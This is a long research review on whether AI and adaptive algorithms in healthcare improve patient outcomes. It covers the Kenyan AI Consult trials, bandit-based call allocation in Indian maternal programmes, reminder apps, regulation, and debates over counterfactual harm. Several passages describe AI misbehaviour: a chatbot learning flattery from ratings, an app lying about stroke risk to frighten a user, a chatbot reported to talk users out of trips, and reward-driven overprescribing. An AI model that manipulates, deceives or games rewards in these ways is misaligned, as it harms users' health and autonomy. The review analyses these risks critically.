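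Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Only 7.9% of those given inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who weren't. Korom and colleagues suggest that people were content when they got the medicines they felt they needed. A system rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere could therefore learn to overprescribe.

Part of the fall in errors may come from changes in the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in recording patients' histories and examinations. When the visits were rated by GPT-4.1 instead of by doctors, treatment errors fell by 22%. Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law as a possible reason for this result, because a language model had already been checking the notes as the clinicians wrote them. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters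 and took part in the analysis.

A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), could distinguish better notes from better decisions. Community health workers at two clinics examined patients and drafted care plans, then revised them after reading a language model's comments. A doctor independently examined and treated the same patients, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The health workers found the comments helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients.

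Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results showed that the model's comments led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to follow, so giving them the final decision did little to filter out unhelpful suggestions.

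This working paper had not been peer reviewed, and many of the patients had problems beyond what the health workers usually handle. It also didn't measure patients' health, because the revised plans never affected their treatment. But its results are a good reason to be cautious about judging an AI system by the notes it helped to write.

### The Kenyan trial

The best evidence on patients so far comes from a later test of AI Consult, also at Penda. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and phoned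 their patients 3 and 14 days after each visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. It is therefore unclear whether the tool prevented any failures.

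The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients in the AI group but only 401 of the controls. The adjusted estimate is the better one, but the benefit it shows is weak evidence because it appears only after adjustment and isn't statistically significant. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These losses are small for most purposes, but the difference of 32 patients matters more here because only about 100 patients in each group had the outcome.

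As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the thoroughness of the notes when the clinician had used the tool. But there was no significant difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. Evaluating AI Consult by its notes alone would therefore make it look like a clear success, even though any benefit to patients is probably small.

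Reviewers who checked 1,000 of the tool's red alerts judged 4.2% of the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial didn't link any serious harm to the tool, but it was too small to rule out rare cases. 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group went into hospital or died.

The trial's planners hoped to see treatment failures halve, from 2% to 1%, and chose the trial's size to detect that change. This is a large effect to expect from a tool whose advice clinicians are free to ignore. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients, and they and their partners decided not to extend the trial. Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year, so the main obstacle is probably the cost of enrolling patients and phoning them afterwards. A health system that can read hospital stays and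 deaths from its own records could study that many patients more cheaply by keeping a permanent control group, and could test the tool again whenever the developer replaced the model.

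## What happened when health programmes let algorithms learn from users' responses?

Some health software changes during use as it learns from how people respond. The programmes researchers have tested are much simpler than a medical chatbot. Their algorithms decide who gets a phone call, or whether to send someone a prompt now.

### How a bandit learns

Many of these programmes use a *bandit algorithm*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler who doesn't know which of several machines pays best has to try them all, but wastes money on the bad ones. A bandit algorithm similarly tries different actions, observes the rewards and increasingly chooses the actions that have brought higher rewards, while still trying the others occasionally.

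An algorithm that learns from users' responses has to keep trying options that did badly at first, because early results can mislead. Suppose a reminder gets people to go for a walk 40% of the time. It will fail on its first three tries about 22% of the time, and an app that dropped it then would never find out how well it works.

A *restless bandit* is a way to share out scarce help among people whose situations keep changing, whether or not anyone helps them. Suppose a charity sends weekly recorded health messages to three women who have all stopped listening, and a health worker has time to phone only one.

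| | Asha | Bina | Chitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of listening next week with a call | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that she continues from one week to the next once she is listening | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Extra weeks of listening from one call | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1 |

Bina is the most likely to listen after a call, but she would probably have listened anyway. Asha responds most strongly but soon stops again. A call to Chitra does the most good because she tends to continue once she has started. If nobody calls again,

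extra weeks = immediate gain ÷ [1 − (chance of continuing − chance of resuming without a call)],

which for Chitra is 0.2 ÷ [1 − (0.9 − 0.1)] = 1.

With thousands of people and repeated calls, the exact solution takes too long to compute, so programmes use a shortcut called the *Whittle index*. A person's index is the smallest reward for not calling her this week that would make calling her no longer worthwhile. Health workers call the people with the highest indices.

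### ARMMAN's calls to mothers

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs mMitra, a programme that sends recorded messages to women during pregnancy and for a year after birth. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and that roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to listen, but there are too few to phone everyone.

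ARMMAN and researchers at Google built a restless bandit to choose whom to call. Its reward was 1 for each week in which a woman listened to more than 30 seconds of at least one message, and 0 otherwise. The system estimated the probabilities from the records of earlier participants. The researchers retrained it between trials, but it did not learn during them.

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports the first trial, which randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups and followed them for seven weeks. All the women continued to receive the recorded messages.

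| | No extra calls | Calls in order of enrolment | Calls chosen by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7,667 | 7,668 | 7,668 |
| Average calls a week | 0 | 225 | 225 |
| Weeks of listening lost, compared with the start | 1,944 | 1,843 | 1,322 |

Calls chosen by the algorithm reduced the loss by 32% compared with no calls (p = 0.044), while calls in order of enrolment made no significant difference. The direct comparison between the two ways of choosing is less certain, because its p-value of 0.098 misses the usual 5% threshold, although Mate and colleagues describe it as significant. The benefit was also modest, as about 1,575 calls prevented the loss of 622 weeks of listening, or 0.4 weeks per call. A woman could count as listening for a week if she heard half a minute.

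*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the algorithm's benefit was not significant in two further trials in 2022, a five-week trial with 44,000 women and a later one with 15,000. The model in the later trial predicted women's behaviour more accurately than the model in the successful 2021 trial, but this did not lead to better results.

The team then trained the model to choose good calls rather than to predict behaviour accurately, and used off-policy evaluation to estimate how well each version would have done. In a trial with three groups of 3,000 women, this version reduced the drop in listening by 31% compared with no calls, while the older version reduced it by 10%. ARMMAN had begun using the system routinely in April 2022, and Verma and colleagues report more than 350,000 mothers served.

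### Did more listening change behaviour?

Listening is a proxy, so the team also tested whether the calls had changed what women knew and did. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, randomised 34,453 women who had enrolled over three months. The algorithm selected 4,495 women in the intervention group to receive calls. It also identified the 4,495 women it would have selected in the control group, who received no call. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024) recommends this kind of comparison because the effect of a few calls is hard to detect in a whole group's average.

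Listening rose by 3.6% among the women who got calls and fell by 8.5% among their counterparts in the control group. Interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in later surveyed 701 women from the intervention group and 850 controls. Among women who enrolled in the first two months, 30.6% of those who had been called were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4% of the controls (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098).

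The women who got calls also scored higher on a question about their baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). An answer counted as correct only if the baby had weighed 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more, so a mother who accurately remembered a lower weight would have scored zero. Dasgupta and colleagues interpret the higher scores as better knowledge, but about 99% of both groups said they knew the weight, so the difference may be in the babies' weights or due to chance.

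Chance could plausibly explain all these results. The paper reports results on 22 questions for women who enrolled in the first two months, and only those on calcium and birth weight were significant at the 5% level. If the calls had no effect and the questions were independent, two or more results would be significant about 30% of the time. Women who enrolled in the third month showed no significant improvement. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that these women were already listening more, so extra listening taught them little.

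The comparison also left out the 1,026 selected women who never answered the health worker's call. The control group got no such calls, so the researchers couldn't remove the same kind of women from it. Women who answer may be more organised or have easier access to a phone. The survey reduces this problem because everyone in it had answered the interviewer's call, but an earlier survey that included women who hadn't answered the health worker couldn't establish an effect on behaviour. The algorithm's calls probably increased listening, but the evidence that they improved health behaviour is weak.

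### Whom the algorithm passed over

In the first week of the 2021 trial, the algorithm called only women who had stopped listening. It had sorted women into 40 clusters by similar behaviour and drew that week's calls from four. It prioritised clusters with a high predicted chance of listening after a call, so it passed over women who seemed unlikely to respond, however much they might have needed the information.

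ARMMAN gives women a risk score, with one point each for low education, low income and not having their own phone. It has found that the score is closely related to health outcomes. ARMMAN's staff told Jain, Varakantham and colleagues that the algorithm gave similar priority to women at very different levels of risk (*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, 2024). Many calls went to women with scores of 0 or 1, who had other sources of help and less to gain.

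In a simulation, an obvious fix made things worse for many high-risk women. The researchers made the reward the same whether or not a low-risk woman listened, so calling her could not increase it. This left 388 of the 597 high-risk women (65%) with no chance of getting a call, presumably because the algorithm still favoured those who would respond best. In another simulated version, a manager stated which groups should get more calls and the software worked out rewards to match, which left only 7 high-risk women with no chance of a call.

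Women who were not chosen for a health worker's call still got the recorded messages and could request a call for free, so the consequences for them were limited. But in the 2023–24 study, women were eligible to be chosen only if they had answered a recorded message in the previous four weeks. This rule avoids calling dead numbers, but it also excludes women who have lost access to a relative's phone.

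The algorithm also doesn't explore. If it wrongly predicts that a woman won't respond, nobody calls her, so the programme gets no data from her that could correct the mistake. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, propose guaranteeing everyone some chance of help in every round. That would be fairer and would produce data on people the model predicts won't respond.

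### When to phone and when to prompt

Kilkari, the Indian government's programme of recorded messages, has more than 10 million registered mothers. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) tested a bandit algorithm that learns in which of seven time slots each woman is most likely to answer, partly by pooling data from women with similar habits. Its reward was an answered call. After three weeks of calls at random times, the bandit chose the times for 6,490 women for two weeks, while 6,416 others continued to get calls at random times. The bandit's group answered 46.3% of calls and the control group 44.8%, a significant difference. But the bandit's group had answered about half a percentage point more of its calls before the test, so the improvement was probably nearer 1 point than 1.5.

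The analysis excluded women who dropped out during the test. Kilkari can remove women who listen too little, so a badly timed call could help push a woman out of the programme and therefore out of the results. The researchers chose an algorithm with a short exploration period partly to prevent such losses.

HeartSteps, the walking app described earlier, gets its reward within half an hour. Its first version ran for 42 days with 37 adults. Up to five times a day, the app chose at random whether to suggest some activity, but it sent nothing if the person was already walking or otherwise unavailable. This is a *micro-randomised trial*, which randomises each action instead of assigning each person to one group throughout, so one person could provide up to 210 comparisons.

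Klasnja and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, found that a suggestion raised the next half hour's steps by about 14% on average, just short of statistical significance. The increase was about 66% at the start but faded over the following weeks, so an algorithm that learned only from the first week would have greatly overestimated the effect of its suggestions. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalysed the data, excluded participants who had never interacted with the app, leaving 27 of the 37.

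The next version, HeartSteps II, ran for a year and kept randomising its suggestions, but *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes it as a single-arm study, so everyone had the app. That design can show whether a suggestion makes someone walk more in the next half hour, but not whether a year with the app makes her fitter, since she might just be taking her evening walk in the afternoon. *Personalized HeartSteps* reports early results from the learning algorithm for eight people. Only one person's steps fell, by 38 per half hour, and that person had been in the study the longest.

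### Charging the algorithm for interruptions

People stop responding to prompts partly because they get tired of them. A reward based on steps in the next half hour misses this because the effect appears later. Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, includes an estimate of this delayed effect in its reward.

Users get an electric toothbrush with sensors, and the app decides before each morning and evening session whether to send a message. The original reward is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus any seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The cap means that the algorithm gains nothing by getting people to brush for ten minutes. For learning, the designers subtract a cost:

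reward used for learning = brushing score − cost of sending a message.

Suppose a message adds 4 seconds to tonight's brushing but irritates the user enough to lose 6 seconds over the following weeks. An algorithm rewarded only for tonight's brushing would learn to send it. Subtracting a penalty of 6 for the later loss makes the net reward −2, so the algorithm learns not to send it. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) explains that the designers still judge the app on the reward without the penalty, so they can't make its results look better by changing the penalty. But they have to estimate the penalty before they know how users will react. They tested their choices on simulated users, based on data from 32 people who had brushed for 28 days without receiving any messages.

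Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that they used a learning algorithm in a registered trial. They planned to enrol about 70 people for ten weeks each, giving 140 decisions per person. A second phase, with a randomised control group, was planned for spring 2025. They analysed how well the algorithm's design worked, but not whether users' teeth were any healthier.

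### Reminders to take diabetes medicine

The REINFORCE trial randomly assigned 60 people with diabetes to receive either text messages or no messages, and gave everyone an electronic pill bottle that recorded when they opened it. The trial's algorithm used pill-taking as its reward and learned which kinds of message were followed by better pill-taking in each patient. After adjustment, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher in the group that got messages (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1).

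Giving pill bottles to both groups was a good safeguard, because people may take their medicine more regularly when they know a device is recording it. But the control group got no messages, so the result doesn't distinguish the effect of learning from that of ordinary reminders. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* recommends testing that difference next, along with long-term clinical outcomes. It also warns that the results may not apply to people without reliable access to a smartphone.

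A larger trial of adaptive prompts, ADAPT, will enrol 150 people recovering from heart problems and follow them for about 36 weeks. About half will get prompts from a learning algorithm, according to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026). Before the algorithm starts learning, each participant must wear a Fitbit for at least eight hours on at least seven days. The app then sends activity suggestions at random, with a probability of 0.5, which provides unbiased data on how people respond. The wearing requirement ensures the algorithm has data to learn from, but people who struggle to wear the device could be stuck at this stage.

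### Would the same safeguards work for a chatbot?

These programmes avoided many of the problems in earlier sections because they gave their algorithms so little freedom. A medical chatbot has much more:

| | What the algorithm decides | When the reward arrives | What records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | Whether to suggest activity | After half an hour | Fitbit |
| Oralytics | Whether to send a message | After the next brushing session | Toothbrush |
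| REINFORCE | Which text to send | Within days | Pill bottle |
| mMitra | Whom to phone | After a week | Phone system |
| Medical chatbot rewarded for health | Almost anything it tells the user | Often after months | A device, a clinic or the user |

The most important safeguard is that none of the available actions is likely to do much harm. A badly timed walking suggestion is annoying, and researchers can read every message in advance. Choosing randomly among these messages is therefore acceptable, but it would be indefensible for a chatbot to choose randomly between "call an ambulance" and "see how you feel tomorrow".

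Short delays also make mistakes easier to correct. HeartSteps could observe up to 210 half-hour outcomes per person in six weeks. A chatbot might exchange 200 messages with a user over six months and then get a single blood pressure reading, making it almost impossible to tell which replies helped. User ratings would arrive sooner, but optimising for them would reward flattery.

The programmes measured outcomes with devices, which would work fairly well for blood pressure but not for depression or pain. They also fixed the exploration in advance, which would work for a chatbot only if developers can restrict what it explores. Developers could let an algorithm choose when to send a reminder, or which of three explanations written by doctors to show, while keeping it from learning new medical advice. This restriction would remove much of a chatbot's usefulness to a company that wants it to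 improve by itself, but the evidence from these programmes supports only this restricted version.

Even these trials provide little evidence about harm. They mostly measured listening, step counts, tooth-brushing and pill-taking, and some were very small. ADAPT will give adaptive prompts to about 75 people. If none of them suffers a serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 4%.

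### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators have begun to decide how much a medical system may change after they approve it. The US FDA finalised guidance on *predetermined change control plans* in December 2024. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to an AI device, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

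The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, but the changes must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. A plan could therefore let a blood pressure coach learn when to send reminders within fixed hours. A plan for a chatbot that could revise any of its advice would be much harder to write, because nobody could list the revisions beforehand. If a plan's tests measure only predictive accuracy, an update that is more accurate but worse for patients could pass them, as in the radiotherapy example. Many walking and tooth-brushing apps don't need such a plan, because the FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules for low-risk wellness products.

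Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which can include medical software that needs an independent assessment under EU device rules. If such a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

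Article 15 fits a system like ARMMAN's well, because a wrong prediction about poor women can keep them from getting the calls that would disprove it. It is less clear that the article covers a chatbot that learns to please its users. The chatbot's replies influence the ratings it later learns from, but a developer could argue that flattery isn't a biased output.

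## What counts as harming a user when the average improves?

Randomised trials such as the one in Kenya compare the average results of two groups. But a group can do better on average even if the advice leaves some of its members worse off. Researchers disagree about whether a designer should give those members special weight or consider only the total.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose we knew how each of ten patients with the same illness would do under two different advice policies, though nobody could know this in practice.

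| Patients | Without advice | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Recover | Recover | Recover |
| 4 and 5 | Recover | Recover | Don't recover |
| 6 and 7 | Don't recover | Recover | Recover |
| 8 and 9 | Don't recover | Don't recover | Recover |
| 10 | Doesn't recover | Doesn't recover | Doesn't recover |
| Total recoveries | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Both policies raise the number of recoveries from five to seven. Policy A helps patients 6 and 7 and leaves nobody worse off. Policy B cures four patients but injures patients 4 and 5, who would have recovered without any advice.

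### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a way to measure this difference. They start from a common philosophical account, in which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They then compare each patient's outcome with the one she would have had under a *default action*, such as no treatment. Write U for how good an outcome is for the patient, Y(a) for her outcome after action a, and Y(d) for her outcome after the default. Then

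expected harm = average of max{0, U(Y(d)) − U(Y(a))}.

The formula assigns zero harm to a patient who benefits, so her gain can't cancel out someone else's loss. Swapping the two U terms gives the expected benefit, and the average effect is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. If a recovery is worth 1, policy A has a benefit of 0.2 and no harm, while policy B has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.2.

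Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while treatment 1's is zero. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

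They also claim that algorithms rewarded only for outcomes are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their environment. This claim is weaker than it sounds for an algorithm that maximises average survival. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action does at least as well on average and causes less harm. Such an algorithm can therefore choose a strictly harmful treatment only when a less harmful one has the same average survival, as here, and even then it need not choose the more harmful one.

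Algorithms with other rewards can do worse. The paper describes a hypothetical AI assistant that manages a woman's health and learns partly from feedback that penalises harmful actions. The assistant seems safe at launch. But a theorem in the paper shows that, under mild conditions, some change in how treatments affect patients would make needlessly harmful choices optimal for it, even after retraining. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely.

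A more serious conflict arises when the harmful treatment is slightly better on average. Suppose treatment 2 now cures 81% of patients and kills 19%. Maximising survival means choosing it, although it kills some patients who would have lived untreated (9.5% of all patients). Richens and colleagues would subtract a penalty, λ times the expected harm, from the average outcome. Treatment 1 still scores 0.80 and treatment 2 scores 0.81 − 0.095λ, so treatment 1 wins if λ is more than about 0.105. Choosing treatment 1 means one extra death in every hundred patients.

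Avoiding harm may sometimes reduce the average benefit by less than this. In the paper's model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, lowering the dose below the one that is best for the average patient could cut expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the average benefit. But that estimate relies on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have done without the drug, which trial data can't confirm.

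The amount of harm also depends on the default used for comparison. If a doctor fails to give a treatment that guidelines require, and the patient dies, the doctor may have harmed the patient compared with standard care but not compared with no treatment. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition that also needs a default, and illustrates it with a customer who leaves no tip, which harms the waiter only in countries where people expect tips. An app that misses a third of dangerous symptoms might harm hardly anyone compared with no advice, but many people compared with the doctor they would otherwise have phoned.

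### Why a trial can't count the people harmed

A large trial of policy A or policy B would find that about 50% of patients recover without advice and 70% with it. Adding more patients wouldn't show which policy the researchers had tested, because they never see the same person both with and without the advice. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even unlimited data can't establish how many people a treatment harms, unless researchers can predict with certainty how each kind of patient would do with it or without it.

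The results do limit the possibilities, however. Anyone whom the advice harms must be among the 50% who would recover without it and the 30% who don't recover with it, so it can't harm more than 30% of patients. If r₀ is the recovery rate without advice and r₁ the rate with it,

max(0, r₀ − r₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(r₀, 1 − r₁).

Information about patients narrows the range. Suppose half of them have mild illness and half severe:

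| | Recover without advice | Recover with advice | Possible share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 70% | 0% to 30% |
| Mild illness | 80% | 90% | 0% to 10% |
| Severe illness | 20% | 50% | 0% to 20% |

Averaging the two halves shows that the advice harms at most 15% of patients.

Now suppose that 70% of each half recover with the advice. The overall rates are still 50% and 70%, but the advice must harm at least 10% of the patients with mild illness. The developer could raise the overall recovery rate to 75% by giving the advice only to patients with severe illness.

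### The case against counterfactual harm

Some statisticians think that decisions should use only averages of this kind. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that a doctor should give each patient the treatment that offers the best chance of recovery for people with the same known characteristics. Any rule that decides differently with the same information will produce fewer recoveries. They call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

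They illustrate the drawback with an invented example from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend that approach. Among men with a certain disease, 49% recover with treatment and 21% without it. Trial results alone show only that the treatment harms between 0% and 21% of them. Mueller and Pearl add records of men who chose for themselves whether to be treated, and the combined data show that the treatment harms exactly 21% and helps 49%. A cautious doctor who wanted at least three men helped for each one harmed would therefore treat none of them, and recoveries would fall from 49% to 21%.

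The same records suggest that a doctor could raise recoveries to 70% by letting each man choose whether to be treated. In this invented population, 70% of the men would choose the treatment, and none of them would recover without it. The other 30% would refuse it, and none of them would recover with it.

*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) sets out an alternative definition, *interventionist harm*, under which a treatment harms a patient if people with her known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. Policy B would then harm nobody if patients 4 and 5 looked the same as the others beforehand. Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither definition, but point out that a patient can almost never learn whether a treatment harmed her in the counterfactual sense. A government couldn't check directly whether a policy to prevent such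 harm had worked.

Mueller and Pearl replied that doctors need counterfactual reasoning to detect some harmful treatments. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answer that the men's example seems to support this only because Mueller and Pearl left the men's own choices out of the comparison. They prove that, in settings like this one, data can reveal counterfactual harm only if the data also reveal a group that does worse on average with the treatment.

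Counting the people harmed can also lead to circular recommendations. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show this with invented results for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease:

| | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
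| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

At least half the patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no antibiotics, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do better on no antibiotics than on weak ones. A system that switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many people as it harmed would therefore go from no antibiotics to strong ones, then to weak ones, and back to none. This happens because the rule counts a few side effects as heavily as a death. The formula from Richens and colleagues accounts for the size of each harm. It avoids the cycle as long as the default stays the same, because each treatment then has a single score.

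Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raise another objection. They imagine someone forced to play Russian roulette who can choose a gun with six chambers or one with seven, each loaded with one bullet. If surviving thanks to the seven-chamber gun counts for only half as much as surviving thanks to the six-chamber gun, the player should pick the six-chamber gun, which is absurd.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same weights can be reasonable elsewhere. They imagine a judge who knows that five in six defendants will avoid rearrest if released, and six in seven if they have to pay bail. If each person's two possible outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes a rearrest in 12%. A judge who thinks it is worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might reasonably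 release defendants without bail. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences are consistent, provided they cover everything that could have happened to a person as well as what did.

This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't change the fact that fewer patients would recover. A patient choosing between a treatment with an 80% chance of survival and one with an 81% chance doesn't know whether the second would kill her. If survival is all she cares about, she has good reason to choose the second.

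### What a designer has to decide

Much of the disagreement disappears when a designer knows more about the users. Both sides would withhold advice from a group that does worse with it on average, so it is worth recording how ill users are and what they would choose for themselves. They still disagree about users whose recorded data are the same but who would respond differently to the advice.

A designer who penalises harm to those people has to guess how common that harm is. Suppose each person harmed counts as much as three people helped. In the trial where recoveries rose from 50% to 70%, the advice could have helped 20 people in every hundred and harmed nobody, which scores 20, or helped 50 and harmed 30, which scores 50 − 90 = −40. The same trial could justify either releasing the advice or withdrawing it. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) describes this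 kind of uncertainty as the main limitation of scores that treat killing a patient as worse than failing to save one.

A designer who maximises the average avoids this guess but can't promise users that the system does no harm. Some harms are easy to identify, such as an injury on a run the app suggested, but others are not. In the ACCORD trial, patients died in both groups, so nobody could tell which deaths the intensive treatment had caused.

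### Frightening someone into better health

Both approaches can miss harms that don't affect the measured outcome. In the formula, U should describe what the user herself prefers, but a developer may use her blood pressure instead.

Suppose a woman has a 1% chance of a stroke in the next year, and tablets would halve it. An app tells her that she will probably have a stroke unless she takes them. She is terrified and takes every tablet, and her blood pressure falls by 10 mmHg. The reading is accurate and the app caused the improvement, so she would count as a success even in a well-run trial.

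But the lie kept her from deciding whether a reduction of half a percentage point is worth the side effects. She might also cancel a holiday or give up her job because of it. If she finds out, she may ignore the next warning, which could be true. She may also be glad that the app frightened her, but she can't say so if the app relies on her never finding out.

Fear alone doesn't make advice manipulative, because an honest warning can be terrifying. A better test is whether the advice would still work if she had all the relevant information the app had, including the reason for its wording. A reminder sent at the time she usually forgets her tablets would pass, and the invented stroke risk would fail. A harder case would be an app that truthfully says the tablets "halve your risk", rather than cut it "from 1% to 0.5%", because more people take them after hearing the first wording.

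A chatbot trained to lower users' blood pressure could learn to exaggerate in this way, as the one in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to talk users out of trips it couldn't book.

### Goals the user doesn't share

Honest advice can still serve the wrong goal. Suppose an 84-year-old woman can expect to live another six years with her current treatment, or six and a half with a stricter one that makes her too dizzy to garden. An app rewarded for how long its users live would recommend the stricter treatment.

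Health economists often use quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year by how good the person's health is, usually from 0 for death to 1 for full health. If this woman rates her life at 0.9 with gardening and 0.7 without it, her current treatment gives her 5.4 quality-adjusted years and the stricter one only 4.55, so the app's advice would make her worse off by her own standards. Average weights from a survey wouldn't solve this problem for someone who values gardening more than most people do.

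Different values can reverse a recommendation even when everyone agrees on the medical facts. Sawant and Stensrud rate tuberculosis outcomes from 0 for death to 10 for a cure without side effects. Strong antibiotics are the best choice when latent tuberculosis is rated 5 and extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis is rated 3, but no treatment is best when the ratings are 8 and 1.

Developers could ask users for their goals and score the app on those. But the app might then raise its score by persuading people to choose easier goals. Recording the goals before the advice begins would prevent some of this, though people also change their goals for good reasons.

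### Population benefit and consent

In public health programmes, many people often accept a burden so that a few can benefit. Suppose an app persuades 1,000 people to take a daily tablet for ten years. The tablets prevent 10 heart attacks, give 50 people muscle pain and make no noticeable difference to the other 940. Epidemiologists call this the prevention paradox, because a measure can do a lot of good overall while offering little to each participant. Nobody can identify the ten beneficiaries in advance, so preventing their heart attacks means also treating people who won't benefit.

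When they start the tablets, all users have the same 1% chance of avoiding a heart attack and 5% chance of muscle pain. Many people would accept those odds if they understood them, and for them consent doesn't conflict with the good of the population. But a professional pianist might refuse a risk of muscle pain that a retired accountant would accept, and the average benefit doesn't show which of them should take the tablets.

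The conflict is sharper when the benefit goes to someone else. Suppose a health service's app tells people with mild chest pain to wait a day, so that emergency departments have more time for sicker patients. This might save lives overall, even if a few users die at home of heart attacks that a hospital could have treated. The public-health argument is that doctors' time is limited, so someone will be worse off however the service divides it. Without the app, other patients might die in a crowded waiting room, and their deaths would matter just as much.

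The argument from consent is that the user asked about her own chest pain, so she will assume that advice to wait is best for her, and she can't agree to a sacrifice she doesn't know she is making. Some public health measures, such as adding fluoride to tap water, are hard to adjust for each household. But an app talks to one person at a time, so it can tell her that the hospital is crowded, explain the risk of waiting and let her decide.

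More people would then go to hospital, and the total benefit might be smaller. If the health service can't treat them all, it can publish a rule about who gets treated first. Patients could challenge that rule, which they can't do when an app presents rationing as medical advice.

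## Can the objective be written so that harming or losing users does not pay?

An app can lower a user's blood pressure by lying about her stroke risk or by giving her good advice. Either way, she takes her tablets because of what the app told her. A developer therefore can't stop the lie by removing every reward for influencing users, because the app also has to influence users to help them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a general form. In its model, an AI system can change a person's preferences and beliefs, which changes how she would rate the system's actions. The paper compares eight objectives a developer might choose. Each one either leaves an incentive for unwanted influence or is too cautious.

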